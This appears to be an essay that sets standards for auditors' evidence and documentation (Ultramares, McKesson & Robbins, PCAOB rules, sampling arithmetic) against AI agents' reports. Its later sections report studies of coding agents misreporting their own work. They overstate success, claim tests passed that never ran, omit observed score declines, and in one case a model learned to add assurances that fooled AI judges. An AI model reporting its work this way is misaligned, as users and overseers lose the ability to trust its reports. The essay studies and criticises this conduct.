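In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered what auditors owe to a lender they had never dealt with. Touche, Niven & Co. had audited the 1923 accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and gave Stern 32 signed copies of its certificate. Touche knew that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors, but did not know which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, although Stern was insolvent. Ultramares, which financed other companies' sales, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one and lent Stern money.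 Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

Much of Stern's apparent wealth came from a single entry. After a junior accountant at Touche had totaled what customers owed, a Stern employee added another $706,843.07, supposedly for sales in December. The 17 invoices behind it were fictitious, and nobody at Touche examined them before the firm signed.

A jury awarded Ultramares damages for negligence, but Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected that claim because he feared that a careless slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, he had allowed a buyer of beans to sue public weighers who certified the wrong weight, although the seller had hired them. The weighers knew which buyer would pay according to their certificate, and for how many beans, whereas Touche, Stern's auditor, did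 not know who would lend to Stern or how much. The House of Lords later limited auditors' liability for similar reasons in *Caparo*.

Cardozo allowed the fraud claim to go to a new trial. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. If it had not checked, its belief that they agreed was no defense, because "fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none." Touche had also given its opinion that the balance sheet showed Stern's true condition. Cardozo thought a jury could find even an opinion fraudulent if its grounds were so flimsy that the auditors could not genuinely have believed it.

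His treatment of the opinion is close to *Derry v Peek*, since poor grounds are only evidence that the auditor did not believe it. He goes further on the certified fact by holding the auditor to her claim to know it. As a result, a lender unknown to the auditor has a remedy if she pretended to make a check, but not if she made it carelessly. This is a sensible distinction, because an auditor cannot control who reads her report but can avoid claiming work she has not done.

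In the following years, American auditors stopped writing "certify" and gave their conclusions only as opinions, which made a report look less like a guarantee. But a modern report still contains a factual claim about the audit itself, so Cardozo's reasoning about pretended knowledge applies to it too.

### The missing stock at McKesson and Robbins

The president of McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, called himself F. Donald Coster but was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. With his brothers' help, he invented a trade in crude drugs, forging orders, invoices and shipping records for goods supposedly held in Canadian warehouses. The company's 1937 accounts listed about $87 million of assets, but some $19 million of that did not exist, including roughly $10 million of inventory and $9 million owed by customers. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, began asking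 questions in 1938, and Musica killed himself that December after his identity came out.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had compared the company's papers with one another and found that they agreed. They had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers, and ordinary American practice did not require either step. The SEC nevertheless concluded in 1940 that the firm had not shown the vigilance and curiosity that an audit needs.

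In 1939 the accountants' professional body began requiring auditors to attend the counting of stock and ask customers to confirm what they owed, where this was practicable and the amounts were significant. A visit to the warehouses would have exposed Musica, because there was no stock to count. Letters to his customers might not have exposed him, because one of his brothers ran an office that sent out mail for an invented trading firm and could have answered them.

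If ordinary practice had remained the only test, auditors could have kept accepting forged papers as long as the papers matched. This weakness, which bankers' references also had in *Hedley Byrne*, was corrected only after a scandal.

### Care, skepticism and supervision

AS 1000 requires an auditor to exercise due professional care, which means acting with reasonable care, diligence and integrity, complying with professional and legal requirements, and exercising professional skepticism. Professional skepticism means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. The auditor may not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. She must consider evidence that contradicts what they say as well as evidence that supports it, and she may not settle for less than persuasive evidence.

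AS 1000 also requires auditors to consider their own possible bias. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC warned that an auditor may concentrate on the risk of honest error and so overlook signs of fraud. A more obvious source of bias is that the company pays for the audit. The auditor must be independent, in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor who knows the circumstances. Rules against owning the client's shares help, but they do not remove the auditor's wish to keep the client.

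Junior staff do much of the testing, as they did for Touche and in *BarChris*. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for assigning and supervising them. She can delegate tasks such as counting stock, but she must determine for herself that the team has dealt properly with significant problems and that enough evidence supports the important conclusions.

### Which evidence is good enough

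The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires "sufficient appropriate audit evidence." Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of misstatement is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. More evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality, which was a problem with Steven Feldman's three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*.

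Evidence is relevant only if it bears on the particular error the auditor is looking for. If she starts with recorded sales and looks for a delivery note behind each one, she may find invented sales, but she will not find a debt that the managers left out of the books, because there is no entry to start from. To look for missing debts, she might examine payments the company made after the end of the year and check when it incurred the debts it was paying.

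AS 1105 ranks sources in general terms:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence that comes only from within the company.
- Information from the company is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies, whose reliability depends on who made and kept them.

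Auditors may gather evidence by asking the company's staff, but the answers alone are never enough to support a conclusion about an important claim in the accounts. An auditor could not have stopped after a few calls in which managers gave reassuring answers, as WorldCom's underwriters did. If two sources disagree, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the disagreement.

The PCAOB recently added a rule about electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor. For example, a company that downloads its bank statement and emails the file to its auditor could change a figure before sending it. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. She must then either test whether the company altered it or test the controls that should prevent alteration.

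This rule first applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will encounter it in their audits for 2026. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents American audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB that its members still had unanswered questions and that some doubted they could comply. The PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement on the rule in September 2025, and its staff published worked examples in October. A large company may pass on thousands of such files, so the firms' difficulty is understandable. But an electronic bank statement is much easier to alter than the paper documents Musica forged to fool his auditors.

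### The audit-risk model

Auditors decide how much to test by thinking about risk. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. It depends on:

- inherent risk, which is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls;
- control risk, which is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or catch the misstatement in time;
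- detection risk, which is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it.

AS 1101 contains no formula, but auditors have long been taught to multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% for a company's sales figure. She puts inherent risk at 80%, because managers' bonuses depend on sales, and control risk at 50%. The risk that a material misstatement exists and gets past the company's controls is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%, so she can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%.

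If she then finds that the controls do not work at all, control risk rises to 100% and the acceptable detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 6.25%, so she has to test more.

With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of favorable conclusions can be wrong. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies like the one with working controls have materially misstated sales, and the auditor's tests catch 35 of these and miss five. The other 60 have fair figures. If she raises no false alarms, 65 companies pass, and five of them, or about 7.7%, should not have passed.

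The percentages are rough judgments, and many auditors use words such as "high" and "low" instead. The formula can also understate the overall risk when one cause increases several risks at once. At McKesson & Robbins, the man who ran the company also produced the documents the auditors read, so a single fraud defeated both the controls and the audit tests. The formula is more useful for deciding where to test harder than for calculating how often audits fail.

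### Fifty-nine clean invoices

Sampling puts a number on one kind of detection risk. Suppose an auditor picks 59 invoices at random from a very large number and finds a genuine delivery behind every one. If 5% of all the invoices were false, each pick would have a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 59 were genuine would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

If more than 5% were false, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1%.

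"95% confidence" means that the method would wrongly pass a company with 5% false invoices less than once in 20 attempts. The chance that this particular company is honest may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew about the company beforehand.

The auditor can choose a sample size to match the detection risk she needs. If an error rate of 5% would be material, the detection risk of 12.5% in the earlier example requires 41 clean invoices, and the stricter 6.25% requires 55. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% requires 299 clean invoices. If she finds one false invoice among the 59, she can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7.8%. She would have needed to plan a sample of 93 to allow for one error and still show that the rate is below 5%.

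These figures hold only if she chooses at random and recognizes every false invoice she picks. If a forged delivery note would fool her one time in five, an error rate of 5% looks to her like 4%, and the chance of a clean sample rises to about 9%. A larger sample reduces the risk of missing false invoices by chance, but it does not make her better at spotting forgeries.

Sampling also measures how many invoices are false, not how much money they represent. Touche told the court in *Ultramares* that it had examined about 200 of Stern's invoices. If a random sample of that size contains no false invoices, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the invoices are false. If Stern had issued 2,000 invoices, the 17 fictitious ones would have been less than 1% of the total, yet they added more than $700,000 to the balance sheet. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for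 sales that Stern had recorded in the usual way, but it was not adequate for the December figure, because nobody had established that the figure represented any actual sales.

AS 1105 lets an auditor choose particular items to test, such as all those above a certain amount or any that look unusual, but she cannot treat the results as representative of the items she didn't test. She can also test every item, which is increasingly practical where software can do the comparison.

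### A record that another auditor can follow

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires an auditor's file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the tests, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB took the idea of an "experienced auditor" from the documentation standard of the U.S. General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government.

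Auditors must document their work in specific detail. An auditor who tests a sample of checks can record the check numbers. If she tests every 40th invoice, she can record the starting invoice and the interval so that someone else can pull the same invoices. She must keep information that contradicts her final conclusion on a significant matter and record how she dealt with it. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement.

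All necessary tests and reviews must be complete before the company can use the report. The auditor then has 14 days to assemble the final file, which the firm must keep for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may delete anything from the file, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason.

If a test later appears to be missing from the file, the auditor must show with other persuasive evidence that she did it. She may explain the written evidence orally, but an oral explanation alone is not enough. The PCAOB would not accept an auditor's word that she had checked, although the Fifth Circuit might have accepted Heather Hersh's. The rule is harsh on an auditor who did the work and failed to write it down, but it makes inventing a check afterwards much harder.

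Most other developed countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing, which also require reasonable assurance, skepticism and a file that an experienced auditor can understand. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1051 Sufficient appropriate audit evidence* reproduces the Canadian version, which adds that consistent evidence from different sources usually gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. The international standards differ from the American rules mainly in details. They ordinarily allow 60 days to complete the file and expect firms to keep it for at least five years. American law also requires auditors of larger public companies to give an opinion on the company's internal controls, which the international standards do not require.

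### When the evidence is missing or unfavorable

An auditor who cannot support an unqualified opinion has other ways to report. Suppose a flood prevents her from entering a warehouse where a furniture company keeps stock. If the stock is material but only a limited part of the business, she can give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for any errors in the stock figure. If nearly everything the company owns is in the warehouse, she gives a disclaimer of opinion, which states that she cannot form one.

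Suppose the auditor gets in and finds the stock ruined, but the managers refuse to reduce its value in the accounts. She now has the evidence she lacked. She can give a qualified opinion if the error is limited. If it makes the accounts misleading as a whole, she must give an adverse opinion, which states that they are not fair.

| | Limited effect on the accounts | Effect on the accounts as a whole |
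|---|---|---|
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| The evidence shows a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

An auditor who departs from an unqualified opinion must give her reasons, so her disclaimer is more informative than the one in Heller's reference. She can't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting a material misstatement she has found. Under AS 1000, an auditor who lacks a reasonable basis for an opinion may not give one, but she may disclaim or withdraw from the audit.

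Investors in American public companies seldom see qualified opinions, because the SEC generally does not accept accounts whose auditor has qualified her opinion over accounting methods or missing evidence. The company has to correct the accounts or supply the evidence. This protects investors from companies that would rather accept a bad report than fix the problem. It also makes every disagreement between auditor and company more serious, because an auditor who withholds an unqualified opinion may keep her client from raising money.

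### Objections to AS 1000

AS 1000 replaced four standards that the PCAOB adopted from the accounting profession in 2003. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The PCAOB received 28 comment letters on its proposal and responded to them in *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024).

The Center for Audit Quality (2023) called the proposed duties to exercise skepticism and follow the PCAOB's guidance "overly broad." It worried that parts of the proposal implied expertise beyond accounting, and argued that investors base some of their expectations on the wording of the standards. An auditor could then face blame for not doing something that no audit can do.

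The final text is narrower on these points than the firms had feared. It applies skepticism to audit evidence and other information an auditor obtains to comply with the PCAOB's rules, rather than to everything she hears. It lists only the PCAOB's published auditing interpretations as guidance she should take into account. It requires the competence she needs for her assigned work. AS 1000 still begins with a "fundamental obligation to protect investors," but a note describes this as context for the other requirements, so it is hard to read as a promise that investors will not lose money.

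The firms accepted cutting the deadline for completing audit files from 45 days to 14, provided they had time to prepare. The PCAOB replied that electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones and that a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. It gave smaller firms an extra year. This is a good answer because the deadline covers only assembling the files, and the testing and review should already be finished.

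In 2026, the PCAOB has changed the rules around these standards but not their core. A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15 and governs how firms manage all their audits. The PCAOB eased it in September, for example by letting firms choose the date of their annual self-evaluation. The trade journalist Jason Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the changes in November. Two paragraphs of the PCAOB's documentation standard also change on December 15, but the rule about oral explanations stays the same.

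The PCAOB is also reconsidering comfort letters, the documents that failed to protect WorldCom's underwriters. According to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026), auditors may currently give limited assurance about later changes in a company's figures only within 135 days of the last period they audited or reviewed. The proposal would extend this limit to the company's next filing deadline. That could help companies that start reporting twice a year instead of quarterly, but underwriters would rely on assurance about changes since older figures.

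### How often inspectors find too little evidence

PCAOB inspectors choose some audits from each firm, largely those with higher risks, and read the files. Their most serious published finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed without enough appropriate evidence. The accounts may still be correct, but as with the filing in *Cooter & Gell*, the fault is complete once the auditor signs.

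Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the percentage of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

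The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that it was 12% in 2020, and that the rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms, whom the PCAOB inspects under a separate program, did much worse, with a rate of 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

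Inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems, so these figures do not show how often auditors in general lack evidence. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also cautions that the findings are not a complete assessment of a firm. Even so, trained auditors with hundreds of pages of standards to follow signed too early in a large share of the audits inspected.

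The improvement in 2025 may be partly an illusion. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) says the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The PCAOB published the reports months later than the year before, without the staff study that had explained the previous improvement. The article estimates a one-in-14,000 chance that random variation explains the Big Four's drop.

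That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, easier selections or more lenient inspectors. The author admits that any suggestion of interference is speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. A company's audit committee, which oversees its auditor, can still ask the audit firm whether its draft inspection report contained findings missing from the published version.

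## How AI agents misreport their own work

PCAOB inspectors compare an auditor's opinion with the audit file. Researchers can check the report of a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and edits software, in much the same way, because the program that runs the agent can log every command and result. Several studies from late 2026 use these logs to examine how agents' reports go wrong, and some estimate how often.

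### False claims in everyday work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between coding agents and developers on public software projects who had agreed to share their logs. The paper looks for "unfaithful" claims, statements about the agent's own work that its records contradict or do not support.

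They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that described work on a task, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One author compared each report with the log, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the log contained evidence against it or the claim went further than the log could support. A claim did not count as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it.

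The 37% figure applies to these reports and may not hold for coding agents in general. SWE-chat attracts early adopters and may lack sessions that went so badly the developer kept nothing. Some of the errors are small. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added 4 for a total of 10.

To sort the errors by type, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims, some of which belong to more than one type:

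| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done," after uploading the code to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The miscounted list of pending tasks |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An edit to one screen, reported as an edit to another |

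This set contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Overstated success may be overrepresented, since a user discovers it as soon as the software fails, while a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for much longer.

The agents had usually done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had combined two versions of the code and passed 225 tests, but then uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

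### Claims of completion in AgentSWE

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder task of building or improving other AI agents. The researchers checked the final reports for two of the three task types, building an agent from scratch and tuning an existing one to score higher. Five models produced 61 such reports. In 40 of them, the agent claimed to have completed the task, and the record contradicted nine of those claims. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

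The researchers counted a report as unsupported only if it conflicted with the agent's own actions, the files it delivered or feedback it had already received. They did not count a report if the agent truthfully described success on its practice cases and then failed the hidden ones. This distinction matters because most of the work was poor, with the agents built from nothing averaging 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. The agents therefore had the means to correct all nine unsupported reports before sending them.

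The other 21 had a clean record partly because the researchers were looking for false claims of completion, which are less common in reports that admit failure. Still, a reader could have trusted the admissions of failure in this sample, whereas more than one in five claims of completion were unreliable.

### No check was run

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined 118 attempts by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral Small 2, at 31 software repair tasks. In one attempt, Devstral edited a function in Django, a framework for building websites, and used a name the program did not recognize. The test program needed that function to start, so it crashed before running either of the two requested sets of tests. The agent had no results from either set, but it claimed to have fixed the fault.

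Gao then started the test program with the original function and restored Devstral's edit just before the tests. Both tests ran and failed. Qwen blocked the tests in a similar way in three attempts at the same task, but never claimed success. All four attempts lacked the same evidence, but only Devstral's report was false.

Gao makes no estimate of how common this is. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, provides some evidence that it is unusual. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and agent software 18 times each on small programming tasks, and compared their final messages with their command logs. One count covers runs in which the agent

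- claimed that the tests passed without having run any;
- ran a destructive command and never mentioned it; or
- edited files and then said almost nothing.

Google's Gemini CLI did one of these three things in five of its 18 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code did in two. Most of the others never did. Because the count combines all three behaviors, claims about tests that never ran may be even rarer.

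### The check came before the last change

A test result applies only to the version that the agent tested. In AgentSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to build an agent that repairs faulty code. Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run. The last edit may have been harmless, but Sol had no way of knowing that.

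Wang and colleagues found six unsupported reports in the tasks that involved building an agent from scratch. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, or for a part of the program that had never run at all.

Yang and colleagues describe a case with more immediate consequences. An agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it examined the previous version, and the new one had not started. A developer who believed the report would have thought users already had the fix.

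Agents could avoid many of these errors by recording which version they ran each test on, much as auditors record the numbers of the invoices they check. The user could then compare that version with the one the agent delivered.

### The check did not test the claim

A developer's plugin froze on startup inside OpenCode, a program for running coding agents. An agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its startup with a "mock client," a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the developer that the plugin should now start normally. The developer tried it at once, and it froze again. According to Yang and colleagues, the word "should" left some doubt, but the agent's closing assurance went beyond what it had tested.

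An official test can also pass code that doesn't fix the bug. In one of Gao's tasks, Django's flush command did nothing, when it should have sent text onward immediately instead of letting it wait in temporary storage. Qwen left the command broken and made the program flush automatically every time it wrote text. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. It passed because of the automatic flushes.

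Gao repeated the test but cleared the record of earlier flushes before giving the command, and Qwen's version failed. It also crashed with outputs that accept text but cannot flush, which had worked before. The report was wrong about the command Qwen had been asked to fix, but it was better supported than Devstral's because Qwen had run the requested tests on its final version and they had passed.

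Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often agents pass their own tests and still fail. They used the histories of 140 software projects to create 280 series of 20 requests each. Ten models worked through each series, starting a new conversation for every request and building on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests graded each request, but the agent never learned the result. On average, the models finished 51% of the series with everything working.

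The agents ran tests before 97% of roughly 55,500 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, and the rate was 8.3% when the agent's own last tests had passed. A passing test run preceded 59% of the failures. A user who knew that an agent's tests had passed therefore had very little extra information about whether a particular request had succeeded.

The agents' tests may still have helped them find and fix many faults before submitting, and the figures would not include those faults. But once an agent has fixed every fault its tests can detect, those tests cannot reveal any that remain.

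In one series, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol added three features to a program, two of which also worked alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to let users combine them. The agent saw that the features were recent and concluded there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It rewrote them so that the two no longer worked alone, tested the combination and submitted the work with the words "Implementation and validation are complete." Its visible tests had passed except for two failures, which the agent considered unrelated. Two hidden tests from the previous request then failed.

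### The agent noticed a problem and left it out

In one of the AgentSWE tuning tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trying to raise another agent's average score on PinchBench, a set of varied tasks. After its second round of changes, it noted that the average had risen from 72.8 to 76.5. It also listed four tasks whose scores had fallen, including a meeting task that dropped from 97 to 0 and a spreadsheet task that dropped from 99 to 5.

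Later rounds scored lower, so the second version became the final one. DeepSeek's report left out all four declines. It also listed two tasks as scoring zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. On the hidden cases, the new version averaged 40.6, compared with 55.8 for the agent it was meant to improve.

DeepSeek wrote down the declines itself, which is strong evidence that it had noticed them but not proof that it meant to hide them. It may have lost track of its earlier notes during a long session, or treated the average as the only result worth reporting. Whatever the reason, the user does not learn about the declines.

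A warning sent to an agent is weaker evidence that the agent understood a problem than a note in its own words. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and claimed that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the automated grader had given both practice cases a score of 5 and reported no matching citations. Qwen3.6 had received that feedback, but the published account doesn't show that it understood it.

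Cuadron and Gupta looked for warnings in a sample of 300 failed submissions by five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output before submission included a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and that test was still listed as failing the last time it appeared. The count does not show how many agents left this out of their reports, since some may have disclosed the failure or explained why they thought it was unrelated.

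Parikh tested a different kind of silence, in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts and the agent goes along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code did this in none of its six replies, and OpenAI's Codex did it in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies when it ran in Gemini CLI and in all six when it ran in OpenCode, so the software around a model can affect what it discloses. This result is also limited evidence that the agents knew about the contradiction, because an agent that doesn't mention it may not have noticed it.

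### Evidence that agents check and report honestly

Some agents consistently test their work. Cuadron and Gupta examined 120 submissions each from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, half of them failures, and found that both models had run tests before every submission. In SWE-chat, the researchers found no unfaithful claims in 273 of the 435 reports.

Parikh also gave agents an easy opportunity to cheat. Each task contained a shortcut that looked like finished work and a hidden check that would expose it. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out occasional cheating, because an agent that cheats in one run out of ten would still have a 28% chance of completing all 12 without cheating.

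These results can be reconciled with the 37% in SWE-chat because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report, including a wrong number or a mistaken explanation. Parikh counted a specific kind of false completion on small tasks. An agent can avoid that kind of false completion every time and still tell a developer that a plugin will start after testing only part of the plugin.

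### How far to trust automated grading

Researchers use AI to help grade agent logs because there can be tens of thousands of them, too many to read by hand. Cuadron and Gupta asked a model to label the cause of each of 4,787 failed requests. On an earlier set of 275 failures, two models had chosen the same label only 55% of the time, so the labels are a rough guide to why agents fail.

The hidden tests were also sometimes wrong. A second model reran 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, to tests that required more than the user had requested or conflicted with the request. Some agents whose work failed may therefore have done what the user asked.

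Checking a report against a log seems more manageable. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. On 2,356 claims, the detector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

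The detector sometimes required too much evidence. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. Human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but the detector rejected it because the agent had not looked for the file afterward. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, in which case its scores are too high.

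Models do much worse when they have to judge the work itself. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models finished code and asked whether it was correct. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The two studies used different material, so their scores are not directly comparable. But it makes sense that a model would notice a health check naming the wrong version more easily than an unknown fault in a program. A second agent that reviews only the code may add little protection.

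### Getting agents to report what they know

Yang and colleagues note that existing guidance asks coding agents to report the commands they ran and the results. The agent with the frozen plugin could have followed that advice and still misled the developer, because it inferred too much from a real result. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The plugin report could have given the 19-millisecond result and added that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked." Nobody has yet tested whether reports like this improve developers' decisions.

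Telling agents to test more has had limited success. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to write extra test cases and run its whole program before submitting. Its average score on a document-translation task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, a gain within the normal variation between runs, and its score on a presentation task barely changed. The researchers did not measure whether the model's reports became more accurate.

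Developers could also train agents on feedback about their reports. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the work, so that an agent gets no extra credit for claiming success. The scoring would have to penalize excessive caution too, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by leaving out things it had achieved.

An agent trained against an imperfect grader may also learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, and AI judges gave it higher scores even though the predictions were no more accurate.

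## How each standard would judge an AI agent's report

Lena maintains an online bookshop's website. The site takes payments through a library, a package of code that connects it to a payment company. The old version of the library will soon stop working, so she asks a coding agent to move the site to the new one. The agent updates the library and runs 412 of the project's 430 automated tests. All 412 pass. The other 18 cover payments in foreign currencies and need a password for the payment company's test server, which nobody has given the agent. The agent then edits one more file to tidy the code and reports, "All tests pass and the migration is complete."

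The last edit broke refunds. One of the 412 tests would have caught this if the agent had rerun it. Lena trusts the report and puts the new version online, and for two days customers who return a book get an error message instead of their money.

Lena is imaginary, but Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found the same two faults in real reports: a claim that went beyond the checks, and a check run before the last change. None of the five standards binds an AI agent, so this section first asks how each would apply if a person had written the same report with the same log.

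### Deceit

Under *Derry v Peek*, Lena would have to prove that the agent did not honestly believe what it wrote. Her best evidence is the agent's log, which lists 18 tests as not run. A person who had seen that list could hardly have believed that all 430 tests had passed. The claim that the migration was complete is harder to attack. Nothing in the log showed that refunds had stopped working, so a person might honestly have thought the last edit was harmless.

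It is also unclear whether an agent has beliefs at all. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley call the search for an AI's state of mind "largely fruitless." In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it will probably become useful to ascribe beliefs to some systems, but they warn that if developers reward a system both for making a false claim and for saying only what it believes, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce avoids the problem by looking for a human who intended the false output or was reckless about it, but no human saw the agent's report before Lena did.

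If the agent could hold a sincere belief, it would escape liability for deceit by writing:

> "I believe the migration is complete."

Lena would learn nothing about the tests from this, and she would have no claim when refunds failed.

For judging agents, the most useful part of the law of deceit is how it treats people who falsely say "I have checked this." A log can show whether a test ran, so a developer can forbid agents to report any check that is missing from the log. This rule would have prevented the report that "all tests pass," and the developer can apply it without first deciding what an agent believes.

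### Negligent misstatement

A claim like the one in *Hedley Byrne* would fit Lena's case better. The agent offered a skill she was relying on, it had good reason to expect her to act on its report, and a competent programmer reruns the tests after editing payment code.

The agent's side could answer that Lena should have run the tests herself, which would have taken one command. In *Steel*, the bank lost because it could have checked the facts just by opening its own file. But Jane Steel was acting for the other side of the deal, while Lena had given the agent the job of testing. If she had to repeat every step, there would be little point in using an agent. She is closer to Mrs Smith, the house buyer who relied on the lender's surveyor.

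The agent could have protected itself with the qualified answer that Lord Reid described:

> "I ran 412 of the 430 tests and they passed, but I edited a file afterward and have not rerun them. The other 18 need a password I don't have."

The agent can write this without checking anything more, and it tells Lena exactly what to do before she puts the site online. When the reader can finish the check herself, an honest account of what was left unchecked is nearly as useful to her as the check.

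The weakness is that an agent could write such a report every time, which would mislead no one but leave Lena to run the tests herself. The tort also requires loss. If she had noticed the broken refunds before any customer did, she might have had no loss to claim for, even though the report was just as false.

### Rule 11

A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has already made a reasonable inquiry, so she cannot avoid the work by admitting that she skipped it. Under a similar rule for agents, the qualified report would not be good enough. Rerunning the 412 tests takes six minutes, and the agent had no reason to stop before doing so. The refund test would have failed, and the agent would have had to fix the fault and test again.

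The 18 remaining tests are different because the agent cannot run them without the password. Here the agent could have used Rule 11's exception for claims flagged as needing more investigation:

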